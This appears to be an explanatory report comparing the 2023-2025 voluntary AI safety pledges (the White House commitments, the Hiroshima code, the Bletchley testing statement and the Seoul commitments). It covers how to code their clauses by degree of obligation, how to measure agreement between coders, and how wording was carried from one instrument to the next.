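# Comparing the voluntary AI commitments of 2023 to 2025: what they asked, who accepted them and whether they held companies to account

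## The pledges being compared

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises by AI companies to take on duties of safety, security or openness that the law does not require. Between July 2023 and February 2025, governments gathered several overlapping sets from the developers of the most capable models. Four matter most: the list the White House negotiated in July 2023, the code of conduct the G7 issued that October, the statement on safety testing from the Bletchley Park summit in November, and the commitments companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Here, *instrument* means any such set, whether it consists of promises or of actions that governments expect.

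A company is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A voluntary promise does not by itself give anyone that power. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, raised this concern in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023): "Voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability."

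### Before July 2023

The voluntary commitments followed a wave of AI principles that *Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces back to the mid-2010s. The wave included the European Union's ethics guidelines and the OECD's recommendation on AI, both from 2019, and a UNESCO recommendation in 2021. Lawyers call such texts "soft law", meaning guidance that isn't legally binding. They dealt in values like fairness and human rights, and it remained difficult to turn those values into something an engineering team could carry out. Binding law moved slowly. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament approved it only in March 2024.

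The boom in foundation models followed. These are large models trained on broad data that other firms can adapt to many uses. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same month, the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the European Union taking part) began a joint process on generative AI under Japan's presidency. The first two pledges grew out of these two efforts.

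### The White House commitments, July 2023

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) reports that the Biden administration announced commitments from seven American companies on 21 July 2023. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, runs to about 1,500 words. It has a preamble from the administration, followed by eight numbered commitments under three headings, with two on safety, two on security and four on trust. Each opens with a one-sentence promise, and a paragraph or more then explains what the companies understand by it. The text's usual verb is "commit".

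The White House text already uses much of the vocabulary of the later pledges. Its first commitment is on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes it as simulating attacks or misuse to work out how to prevent them. For example, a tester might pose as a malicious user and try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon. A company's own staff carry out internal red-teaming, and outsiders it brings in carry out external red-teaming. The White House text says red-teaming is still "an open area of scientific inquiry", so companies that promised it were not promising to follow a settled procedure.

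Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model, even without the developer's consent, so companies guard them against hackers and disloyal employees. Some developers, including Meta, have published weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release.

The companies also agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry association, not a regulator, and is concerned with frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Ee and O'Brien took the launch as a sign that the companies were serious, but noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders, although they had accepted the same commitments.

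There are two official versions of this instrument. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, and the text for that round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, keeps the same eight commitments. It revises the statement of which models they apply to and adds a sentence recognising that different firms have different responsibilities. It also omits the preamble, in which the administration had called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), retains the idea, describing the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024, as the White House announced in a progress report on Biden's executive order on AI.

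As early as 2023, Ee and O'Brien asked whether the commitments would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

### The Hiroshima code, October 2023

The administration had promised in the July preamble to work with allies on an international code of conduct, and the G7 produced one within about three months. The G7 leaders welcomed the code and a set of guiding principles in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), dated 30 October, and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to applying the code. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider policy framework that included both texts. CSIS counts twelve principles in that framework. Eleven reappear in the code as instructions to developers, and the other concerns responsible use.

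The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is the longest of the four instruments, at eight pages and more than 2,000 words. It has an introduction of about a page and a half, followed by eleven numbered actions. The actions follow the lifecycle of a system only loosely. The first concerns risk during development, the second concerns what happens after deployment, and the rest cover reporting, governance, security, research and data.

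In the G7 code, governments address companies, and the companies promise nothing. The G7 described the code as "voluntary guidance" and a living document open to revision. Most sentences state what organisations "should" do or what the G7 "encourages", and firms, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse the code. A few sentences say "Organizations commit", but the code names no organisation that has committed to anything, so a count of promises based on verbs would wrongly include them.

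### The Bletchley testing pledge, November 2023

Three days later, on 2 November, the UK closed the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park with a session of governments and AI companies. The text that involves developers is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which its subtitle describes as a chair's statement of session outcomes. People often confuse it with the Bletchley Declaration, which the summit had produced the day before and which only states endorsed.

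The document has about 850 words and no numbered commitments. It opens by naming the participants and recording that they "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. It then sets out five points that the participants acknowledged, four things that governments plan to do with one another, and the launch of a new British testing body. Most of the plans are for governments, and developers are mentioned mainly as having a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests.

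"Pledge" is therefore a generous word for the statement, which goes no further than a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The government made the commitment sound firmer in its press release of the same day, writing that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan", and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke of a historic agreement.

Sunak argued that government should be involved because only the developers had been testing new models for safety, and they should not "mark their own homework". The UK responded by creating an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches how to test them. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for deployment in 2024. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was already speaking of an American counterpart,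 and in May 2024 ten countries and the European Union said they aimed to build an international network of such bodies. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The UK and the Republic of Korea brokered the last of the four pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies accepted them at first. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts four more in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions to the list of companies on 7 February 2025.

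AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial plain-text copy in an archive of AI governance documents, is about 900 words long. It has two introductory paragraphs, eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes, and some definitions at the end. Five of the numbered paragraphs cover identifying, assessing and managing risk, one covers accountability, meaning governance inside the company, and two cover transparency towards outsiders.

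These commitments asked companies to promise results rather than follow a list of practices. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would achieve those results. The framework is the company's own policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, and it includes thresholds, which are the levels of capability or risk at which the company must act or must not proceed. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. None of the other three instruments set developers a deadline. The commitments also left a great deal to the companies, since each signatory could produce a different framework.

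### Why these four

This comparison covers instruments that governments brokered or issued between 2023 and 2025, that address AI developers, and that have no legal force of their own. It therefore excludes the Bletchley Declaration, which is an understanding among states, and the AI Act, which is legally binding.

It is less clear whether the UK's paper on "emerging processes" for frontier AI safety counts as a pledge. The government issued it for developers shortly before Bletchley, and it has no legal force. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes the processes as a source of inspiration and good practice, and says that they are not policy that anyone must enact. The Hiroshima code is also guidance, but the G7 leaders asked developers to commit to it, so it makes sense to ask whether a given company did.

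The condition "no legal force" excludes only instruments that a regulator can enforce directly. CSIS argues that a non-binding code can still have practical and even legal effects, because companies may adopt it as a standard of good corporate governance, parties may refer to it in private contracts, and it may bear on liability in civil cases.

Several smaller instruments also meet the conditions, but these four form the core because the governments involved treated them as one line of work. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the Seoul commitments "build on" the Bletchley agreements, the American commitments and the Hiroshima code. The leaders at Seoul took note of the new commitments, supported putting the Hiroshima code into operation and acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement, in texts reprinted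 in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The participants were largely the same, too. All seven G7 governments took part in the Bletchley session and joined the Seoul Declaration, and the White House had consulted the other six while developing the American commitments.

### Smaller instruments

Canada's code on advanced generative AI took effect on 27 September 2023 (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct*, 2023). The OECD (2026) summarises it as measures grouped under six outcomes. The code meets every condition and is outside the core only because one country wrote it and the later instruments do not build on it.

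The Munich elections accord of February 2024, which dealt with deceptive AI content in that year's elections, does not meet the first condition because technology companies led it. The Seoul AI Business Pledge of May 2024 is separate from the Seoul commitments of the same month and covers innovation and inclusion as well as safety. In September 2024, the White House announced company commitments that addressed only image-based sexual abuse, following a public call to action earlier that year. The EU AI Pact, from the same month, is a European Commission scheme for companies to begin applying parts of the AI Act before they are legally required to.

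| Instrument | Date | Broker or issuer | Form | Place in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023; second version 12 September 2023 | US government | List of eight promises under three headings; about 1,500 words in the July version | Core |
| Canada's generative AI code | 27 September 2023 | Government of Canada | Code of conduct; six outcomes | Secondary |
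| Hiroshima code | 30 October 2023 | G7, under Japan's presidency | Code of conduct; eleven actions; eight pages | Core |
| Bletchley testing pledge | 2 November 2023 | UK government, as summit chair | Chair's statement of session outcomes; no numbered commitments; about 850 words | Core |
| Munich elections accord | February 2024 | Technology companies | Industry accord | Secondary |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | UK and Republic of Korea | Three outcomes in eight numbered paragraphs; about 900 words | Core |
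| Seoul AI Business Pledge | May 2024 | Companies, alongside the Seoul summit | Joint company pledge | Secondary |
| Image-based sexual abuse commitments | September 2024 | US government | Company commitments on one harm | Secondary |
| EU AI Pact | September 2024 | European Commission | Company pledges made ahead of binding law | Secondary |

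## Coding the texts so that they can be compared

The four core instruments differ too much in form to be compared directly. Social scientists handle such material with content analysis. They divide texts into units, sort each unit into categories under written rules, and have a second person repeat the sorting to check whether the rules lead to the same answer. They call the categories codes, the rules a codebook and the body of texts a corpus. Several choices made during coding can determine the result of the comparison.

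### Corpus and unit

A large corpus shows which ideas are common, but weighing each clause is easier in a small one. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) used a large corpus to find out whether the world was converging on a view of ethical AI. They searched four web pages that collect links to guidelines, searched Google for six phrases, followed the references in what they found, and looked for new texts until April 2019. They found 84 documents from companies, governments, universities and others. They warn that the search may have favoured texts in English. The US and the UK account for 34 of the 84, and no African or South American country has a document of its own.

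Other surveys used narrower rules. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) included only guidelines that mapped the field of AI ethics comprehensively and were no more than five years old. It also excluded corporate policies, with only a few exceptions, which left 21 guidelines. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) covers 883 documents but leaves out those from private companies and foreign governments. Either rule would remove much of the material for a study of company pledges.

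With only four instruments, the harder task is choosing which version of each to code. The White House text has a July and a September edition. The AGORA archive collected its copy of the Seoul commitments in September 2024, before the UK government added companies to the official list. The archive also changes, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 by June 2026. A coder should therefore work from the official text and note its date.

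Researchers can code a whole document, a clause or a single verb phrase. Coding whole documents is quick and suits a corpus of hundreds, but it favours longer texts, since eight pages offer more chances to touch on a subject than 850 words do. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes this approach at the archive's launch in July 2024, when annotators decided whether each of 77 codes applied anywhere in a document. The median document received 8 codes and the most heavily coded received 43. The paper acknowledges that a reader can't always tell which passage justifies which code. Annotators now tag most documents segment by segment, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*.

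Coding each verb phrase separately captures the most detail. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, companies "will" assess the risks of their models, but those assessments "should" consider the results of evaluations "as appropriate". A coder who treats the paragraph as one unit has to pick one of the two verbs. But splitting every sentence this way multiplies the work and creates new disputes about where one unit ends. For four short texts, the clause on a given subject is the better unit, provided the codebook has a rule for clauses that mix stronger and weaker verbs. The simplest rule is to grade the strongest verb that governs the subject.

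### What earlier surveys counted

Some researchers drew their codes from the texts themselves. One member of Jobin's team tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these into thirteen categories and merged those into eleven. This method can pick up subjects that nobody expected, but another team might well group the same passages differently. Others fix the codes in advance. AGORA's designers took their risk codes from a framework by the US standards agency NIST, which makes their results easier to compare with other work, although a subject outside the framework may go unrecorded. They developed their codes for governance strategies as they went along.

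Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld and colleagues (2020) sorted the contents of 36 documents into eight themes, including privacy, accountability and human control of technology. Documents counted under the same principle can still disagree about it. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents diverged on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to carry them out. Some of the texts that called for transparency called for companies to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of limitations or of investments in AI.

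The surveys of 2026 are larger and use graded scores, but the grades mostly measure coverage. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 AGORA documents from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors. To reach "good coverage", a document needs clear and specific references to the subject and at least several sentences of description, so a long discussion of a risk can outscore a one-line ban. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre behind AGORA, the MIT team also recorded each document's legislative status. This helps to distinguish bills from enacted laws, but two voluntary texts with the same status can still differ in force from clause to clause.

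AGORA's tags also fail to distinguish requirements from recommendations. Its code for evaluation applies to any text "requiring, encouraging, etc." the systematic evaluation of AI systems, so a statute that orders an audit and a code of conduct that recommends one receive the same tag. This doesn't matter to someone searching the archive for texts about audits, but a comparison of pledges depends on the distinction. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) reports a high degree of interoperability between the Hiroshima code and the national frameworks of G7 members. Those frameworks range from soft guidance to the EU's binding AI Act, so texts that agree on principles can still leave a company with very different duties.

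### A scale for obligation

The remedy is to record each clause's subject and how far it binds the developer. The following scale measures how binding each clause is.

| Grade | Label | What the coder must find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Nothing on the subject |
| 1 | Mentioned | The subject appears, but nobody asks developers to act on it |
| 2 | Encouraged | Governments or others advise developers to act ("should", "are encouraged to") |
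| 3 | Promised | Developers who accepted the text undertake to act ("will", "commit") |
| 4 | Promised with a deadline or test | As grade 3, with a date, or a stated criterion for judging whether the developer kept the promise |

The Seoul commitments include examples from both ends of the scale. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, which earns a 4. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as the public are involved in assessing risk, which is a promise to explain but only a mention of involvement.

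The grade depends on who is speaking as well as on the verb. The "Organizations commit" sentences of the Hiroshima code get a 2 because they are the G7's words. Taking off a grade for each escape phrase, such as "as appropriate", would reclassify many promises as advice, so it seems better to keep the grade and log the phrase in a separate column. Coders should also not average the grades. The grades run in order, but the step from advice to promise is not obviously the same size as the step from silence to mention, so a mean grade of 2.3 has no clear meaning.

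### Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who finds a flaw in a product and reports it responsibly. Software companies offered bug bounties long before they had chatbots. In an AI system, the flaw may be an ordinary security hole or a way of wording a request that gets the model to behave unsafely.

In the fourth White House commitment, companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to include their AI systems in bounty programmes they already run. This is a grade 3 because the text sets no date and no standard for an adequate programme. A coder could argue for a 4 because anyone can check whether a bounty programme exists, but the lower grade is safer.

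In the second action of the Hiroshima code, the G7 encourages organisations to consider making it easier for outsiders and users to report problems, and gives bounties, contests and prizes as examples. This scores a weak 2, because the advice is only to consider the idea. The Bletchley testing pledge doesn't mention rewards, so it scores 0.

At Seoul, companies promised to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". This promise appears in the second introductory paragraph, where companies affirm their commitment to a list of current best practices. The document's deadline applies to the safety framework, not to these practices, so the grade is 3.

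| Instrument | Wording on rewards | Means named | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Companies promise rewards for responsible disclosure | Bounties, contests, prizes, or inclusion in existing bounty programmes | 3, promised |
| Hiroshima code | G7 encourages organisations to consider easing reports by outsiders | Bounties, contests and prizes, as examples | 2, encouraged |
| Bletchley testing pledge | None | None | 0, absent |
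| Seoul commitments | Companies promise to give outsiders an incentive | None | 3, promised |

A theme count would group the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments together because all three cover vulnerability reporting. The scale separates the G7's advice from the companies' promises. The column on means shows, as the grades do not, that the Hiroshima code is more specific than the Seoul commitments although it binds less. A company could plausibly claim to have met the Seoul wording by publicly thanking researchers, while the White House wording calls for a prize, a contest or a bounty. The Seoul clause is also harder to follow up, because companies promised public transparency about numbered paragraphs I to VI and the clause is in a list of best practices outside them.

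### Coding twice and measuring agreement

A single coder may apply a rule consistently but oddly, so someone else should code the same texts without seeing the first set of grades. Many projects do less than this. In AGORA, a second annotator reviews the first one's work and discusses any disagreements, which catches slips but may bias the reviewer towards the first annotator's choices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a method that takes less work, in which two researchers validate records flagged as low-confidence, but this flag misses mistakes made with confidence.

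Raw agreement overstates success, because two people who guess will often match. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

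Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, read 40 clauses and decide whether each contains a promise. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Ben: promise | Ben: no promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: promise | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Ana: no promise | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Ana and Ben agree on 18 + 14 = 32 clauses, so $p_o = 32/40 = 0.8$. Ana finds a promise in 60% of the clauses and Ben in 50%. By chance they would both find a promise in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of clauses and both find none in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so $p_e = 0.5$. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This estimate is imprecise because there are only 40 clauses, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.85. Ana alone finds a promise in six clauses and Ben alone in only two, so they should probably look again at how their codebook defines a promise.

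Kappa can be misleadingly low when one category is rare. Suppose that in another 40 invented clauses, Ana alone finds a deadline in two, Ben alone finds one in two others, and neither finds one in the remaining 36. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. Most AGORA codes don't apply to most documents, so Arnold and colleagues faced this kind of skew and used two other coefficients, Guilford's g and Gwet's AC1, which are 0.80 and about 0.89 for the invented clauses. In their own test, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. AC1 averaged 0.83 but fell as low as 0.43 for some codes, so a high average doesn't mean that every code is reliable.

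Plain kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad. On the obligation scale, confusing "encouraged" with "promised" is a smaller error than confusing "absent" with "promised". Weighted kappa allows for this by counting each disagreement according to the number of grades between the two answers:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed weighted disagreement}}{\text{weighted disagreement expected by chance}}$$

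Language models could serve as a second coder. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) reports a test of five models at the Japan AI Safety Institute. Each model compared a British research agenda with nine other policy documents, rating the similarity of each pair on 15 subjects from 0 to 5. Three human experts did the same for two of the pairs. The experts' scores were generally close to one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average. An error of that size on the obligation scale would record advice as a promise. The experts all worked from the same machine-extracted lists and summaries, so their agreement doesn't show whether the extraction missed a clause.

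### Where coding goes wrong

Coding a press summary instead of the text is probably the most common mistake. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the White House fact sheet, not the commitments themselves. In the fact sheet, companies commit to "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities", but rewards are not mentioned. Anyone who coded the bounty clause from that entry would give the White House commitments a 0 instead of a 3, and conclude that companies first promised rewards at Seoul.

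Database labels can mislead in the same way. Digital Policy Alert's *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems* files the White House commitments as a "testing requirement", despite the word "voluntary" in its title. AGORA lists those commitments as enacted and the Seoul commitments as proposed, so a researcher who filtered for enacted documents would miss Seoul. AGORA also attaches eight governance-strategy tags to the White House entry and six to the Seoul one. This difference is not evidence that the White House asked for more, because one set of tags describes a fact sheet and the other still awaits review by a second editor.

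Coders can mistake preamble text for a promise or overlook a promise made there. The "first step" passage in the July preamble was the Biden administration's view, and signing did not commit any company to support legislation. A coder who counted the passage as a promise would also wrongly conclude that the commitments weakened in September, when the preamble disappeared. AGORA's annotators mark text as non-operative when it has no practical effect, as with explanatory preambles. But coders have to judge a passage by its effect rather than its position. Anyone who skipped everything before paragraph I of the Seoul commitments would miss the vulnerability promise and the deadline for safety frameworks.

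Semitsu and colleagues give a pair of documents a similarity score of 0 on a subject when their content on it is mostly different, and also when one of them doesn't cover it. A reader can't tell from a 0 whether the documents conflict or one of them leaves the subject out. The Bletchley testing pledge, for example, gets a 0 on rewards because it was about testing. Nobody at that session rejected bounties or released any company from a promise made in July. A crosswalk, the table that sets matching clauses side by side, needs a separate entry for outright refusal because no grade on the scale records it.

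A grade of 3 on the obligation scale means that companies made the promise, not that they kept it. Conduct has to be measured separately. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored companies against the White House commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators.

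## Tracing wording from the White House list to Seoul

The clause on rewarding people who report flaws appears in nearly the same words in three of the four core instruments. This agreement would be a reason to think the idea sound if three groups of drafters had arrived at it separately, but it is much weaker evidence if each group copied from the last. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s that customs common to several societies count as separate evidence only if the societies didn't borrow them from one another.

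### Telling a copy from a coincidence

Long or unusual phrases shared by two texts are the best evidence of copying. Almost any two texts on AI safety will mention "risk assessment", but a run of twenty identical words hardly ever arises by accident. A shared order is also evidence, because eight items can be arranged in 40,320 ways and two independent lists are unlikely to match throughout. A chance match is still more likely than 1 in 40,320, since drafters tend to start with testing and end with benefits to society. Officials' own statements can show that they meant to reuse a text. Publication dates can help rule out a direction of borrowing, but not conclusively, because governments circulate drafts for weeks before they publish.

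Two texts may still match because both drafters worked from a third. Scholars who reconstruct the ancestry of manuscripts handle this by looking at the places where copies differ. If text C agrees with text B where B departs from A, whoever wrote C probably had B, or a source that B drew on, and not only A. Copying mistakes are especially useful, because a phrase that makes sense in one text but not in another usually came from the first.

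### What changed between July and September 2023

Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described the September commitments as "mirroring" those of July. The eight headings are identical word for word, but the White House made six changes to the text under them and the paragraphs before them.

| Place | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
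| Opening sentence | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| Opening paragraph | No such sentence | Actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles, and risk management is specific to each system's capabilities |
| Scope sentence | Compares a model with the industry frontier | Compares a model with the company's own best |
| Commitment 1, on the value of red-teaming | No qualifier | "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" |
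| Commitment 1, five areas of risk | Companies will give them significant attention | The same, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |
| Commitment 2, what a forum can do | No qualifier | The privacy and contract qualifier again |
| Commitments 3 to 8 | | No change |

The privacy and contract qualifier, which looks like the most serious retreat, has a limited effect because of where it appears. In commitment 1 it is in a sentence about what companies "understand", namely that red-teaming is essential, and the later sentence promising a red-teaming regime is unchanged. In commitment 2 it applies to what the forum "can" do, which nobody had promised. A company could still cite the qualifier to explain why it withheld something.

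In July, companies promised to give significant attention to all five areas, from biological weapons to bias. The September text added "where relevant", which let a company skip any area it judged irrelevant to its model. This is reasonable for a firm like Adobe, which joined in the second round and is better known for image software than for general-purpose chatbots. But the company makes that judgement itself, and the text includes no commitment to explain what it skipped. The clause keeps its grade of 3 on the obligation scale, and the coder logs "where relevant" as an escape phrase.

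### From the White House to the G7

About a week after the White House announced the list in July, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, and Raimondo wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the US would work through the G7 to "expand and internationalise these commitments". The following May, the State Department claimed that the US had done so in its *International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), in a passage reposted as *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*.

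The European Commission gives a different account. Its *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* dates the Commission's intention to work on a code to a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council on 31 May 2023, seven weeks before the White House list. CSIS gives a third account, that the code builds on existing policies in all the G7 nations.

These accounts can all be true, because a project, its ideas and its wording can have different origins. The wording is largely American. Both the White House list and the G7 code ask developers to consider how systems might aid cyberattacks, and both add that such abilities may have defensive uses. The two passages share 27 consecutive words. Similar national policies would explain why both texts mention cyberattacks, but not why they qualify the point in the same words.

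The code also contains errors typical of copying. The July list of ways to misuse a model for weapons is "development, design, acquisition, or use", and the code has the same list without the comma after "design". After its list of risks, the code refers to "Organizations making these commitments", although no organisation makes any in it. The July text uses "Companies making this commitment" throughout, where the phrase makes sense. The code's stray "Organizations commit" sentences probably come from the July text too.

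Matching the code's actions to the commitments gives the following result.

| Hiroshima action | White House commitment | Main additions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify and reduce risks | 1 | Nuclear risks, threats to democratic values, chain reactions |
| 2. Vulnerabilities after deployment | 4 | Monitoring for incidents and misuse |
| 3. Public reporting | 6 | Risks to human rights; updating of reports |
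| 4. Information sharing | 2 | Reporting of incidents |
| 5. Governance and risk management policies | None | New |
| 6. Security controls | 3 | Physical security; regular reviews |
| 7. Content authentication | 5 | Telling users when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 8. Research on risks | 7 | Disinformation, intellectual property, environmental effects |
| 9. The world's greatest challenges | 8 | UN Sustainable Development Goals |
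| 10. International technical standards | Parts of 2 and 5 | A separate action |
| 11. Data input, personal data and intellectual property | None | New |

The numbered matches in the middle column run 1, 4, 6, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 from top to bottom. The drafters moved commitments 4 and 6 forward and left the other six in their original sequence. Of the 40,320 possible orders, 891 (about 2%) keep six or more items in sequence. The order is weaker evidence than the shared phrases, but it supports the same conclusion.

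The new actions come from other sources. According to CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, the G7's statements in 2023 had already called for cooperation on intellectual property, including copyright. Action 11 asks developers to respect both. The eleven-part structure was public before the code, because the European Commission released the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* for comment on 13 October 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, the draft had eleven principles, which the EU and the G7 members had developed jointly, and people had one week to respond.

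It isn't clear which American edition the G7 drafters used. None of the September qualifiers appears in the code, which suggests they used the July edition. But the code contains many looser phrases, such as "as appropriate", that have the same effect, and most of the wording it borrowed is the same in both editions.

### Scaling policies as a second source

Neither the White House list nor the Hiroshima code contains the word "threshold". Thresholds came into the pledges through companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit.

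The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, set out nine processes that a developer's safety policy might cover. The first was responsible capability scaling, which the government said at the time several companies were already putting into action. The government attributed the next six to the July commitments and suggested two more of its own, on preventing misuse and on controlling training data.

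The UK government had also asked leading developers to outline their policies in the same nine areas. A page it published alongside the paper shows that seven did so, the same seven companies that had made the July commitments. The nine areas therefore linked the American list to the scaling policies seven months before Seoul.

Under capability scaling, the paper recommends seven practices:

1. assessing risks before developing or deploying a model, and monitoring them afterwards;
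2. setting risk thresholds in advance;
3. committing to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assessing the remaining risk;
4. adapting safeguards to each stage of deployment;
5. preparing to pause if the safeguards aren't in place;
6. sharing details with governments and other companies;
7. setting up internal accountability, with outside verification.

It can be hard to tell whether similar wording was copied or came from a common source, as the clauses on data controls show. The British paper has a process on "data input controls", and the G7 code, issued three days later, has an action on "data input measures". That left little time for copying, and the G7 draft already had its eleven principles two weeks before the British paper. The clauses also have different purposes, since the British one is mainly about keeping dangerous material out of training data and the G7 one is about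 bias, privacy and copyright. Officials from the same governments were probably drawing on the same discussions.

### Testing the two-source account of Seoul

The introduction to the Seoul commitments appears to be a list of practices taken from the White House, while the numbered paragraphs appear to be a scaling policy. If so, the two parts should differ in vocabulary, and each should match its source.

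The introduction closely follows the White House list. In AGORA's copy of the text, its second paragraph lists eight practices in the same order. The clause on protecting model weights repeats the July heading unchanged, and those on information sharing, AI-generated content and public reporting are shortened July headings. The clause on vulnerabilities changes only the verb, from "incent" to "incentivize". The same sentence begins with the British spelling "organisations" but later uses "incentivize" and "prioritize". British writers may use "-ize", but the mixture within one sentence suggests that someone pasted in American text.

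The Seoul list ends with the eighth White House commitment, on using AI for society's greatest challenges. The British paper's six processes leave that commitment out, so the list didn't reach Seoul through that paper. The Seoul wording is "the world's greatest challenges", as in the Hiroshima code, so the drafters may also have worked from the code. But the phrase is common, and Blinken and Raimondo had written of "the world's biggest challenges" in July.

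The Seoul text keeps the core of each heading in the White House list but cuts almost all the detail that followed. It omits watermarking, fairness, bias and privacy, and its clause on information sharing doesn't specify what companies will share or with whom. In the clause on red-teaming, "severe and novel threats" replaces a list that included societal risks. A company that accepted only the Seoul text therefore promised less on these subjects than one that had also accepted the White House list.

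The numbered paragraphs match the scaling practices nearly as well. "Threshold" or "thresholds" appears ten times in them and never in the introduction. "Red-teaming" appears once in the introduction and never in the numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to IV cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards and the decision not to proceed, in the same order as the British practices. Paragraph VI covers internal accountability, VII covers disclosure to the public and governments, and VIII covers involving outsiders. No Seoul paragraph is devoted to adapting safeguards to each stage of deployment. Paragraph V, a promise to keep investing in better methods, only loosely resembles the British advice to refine thresholds over time.

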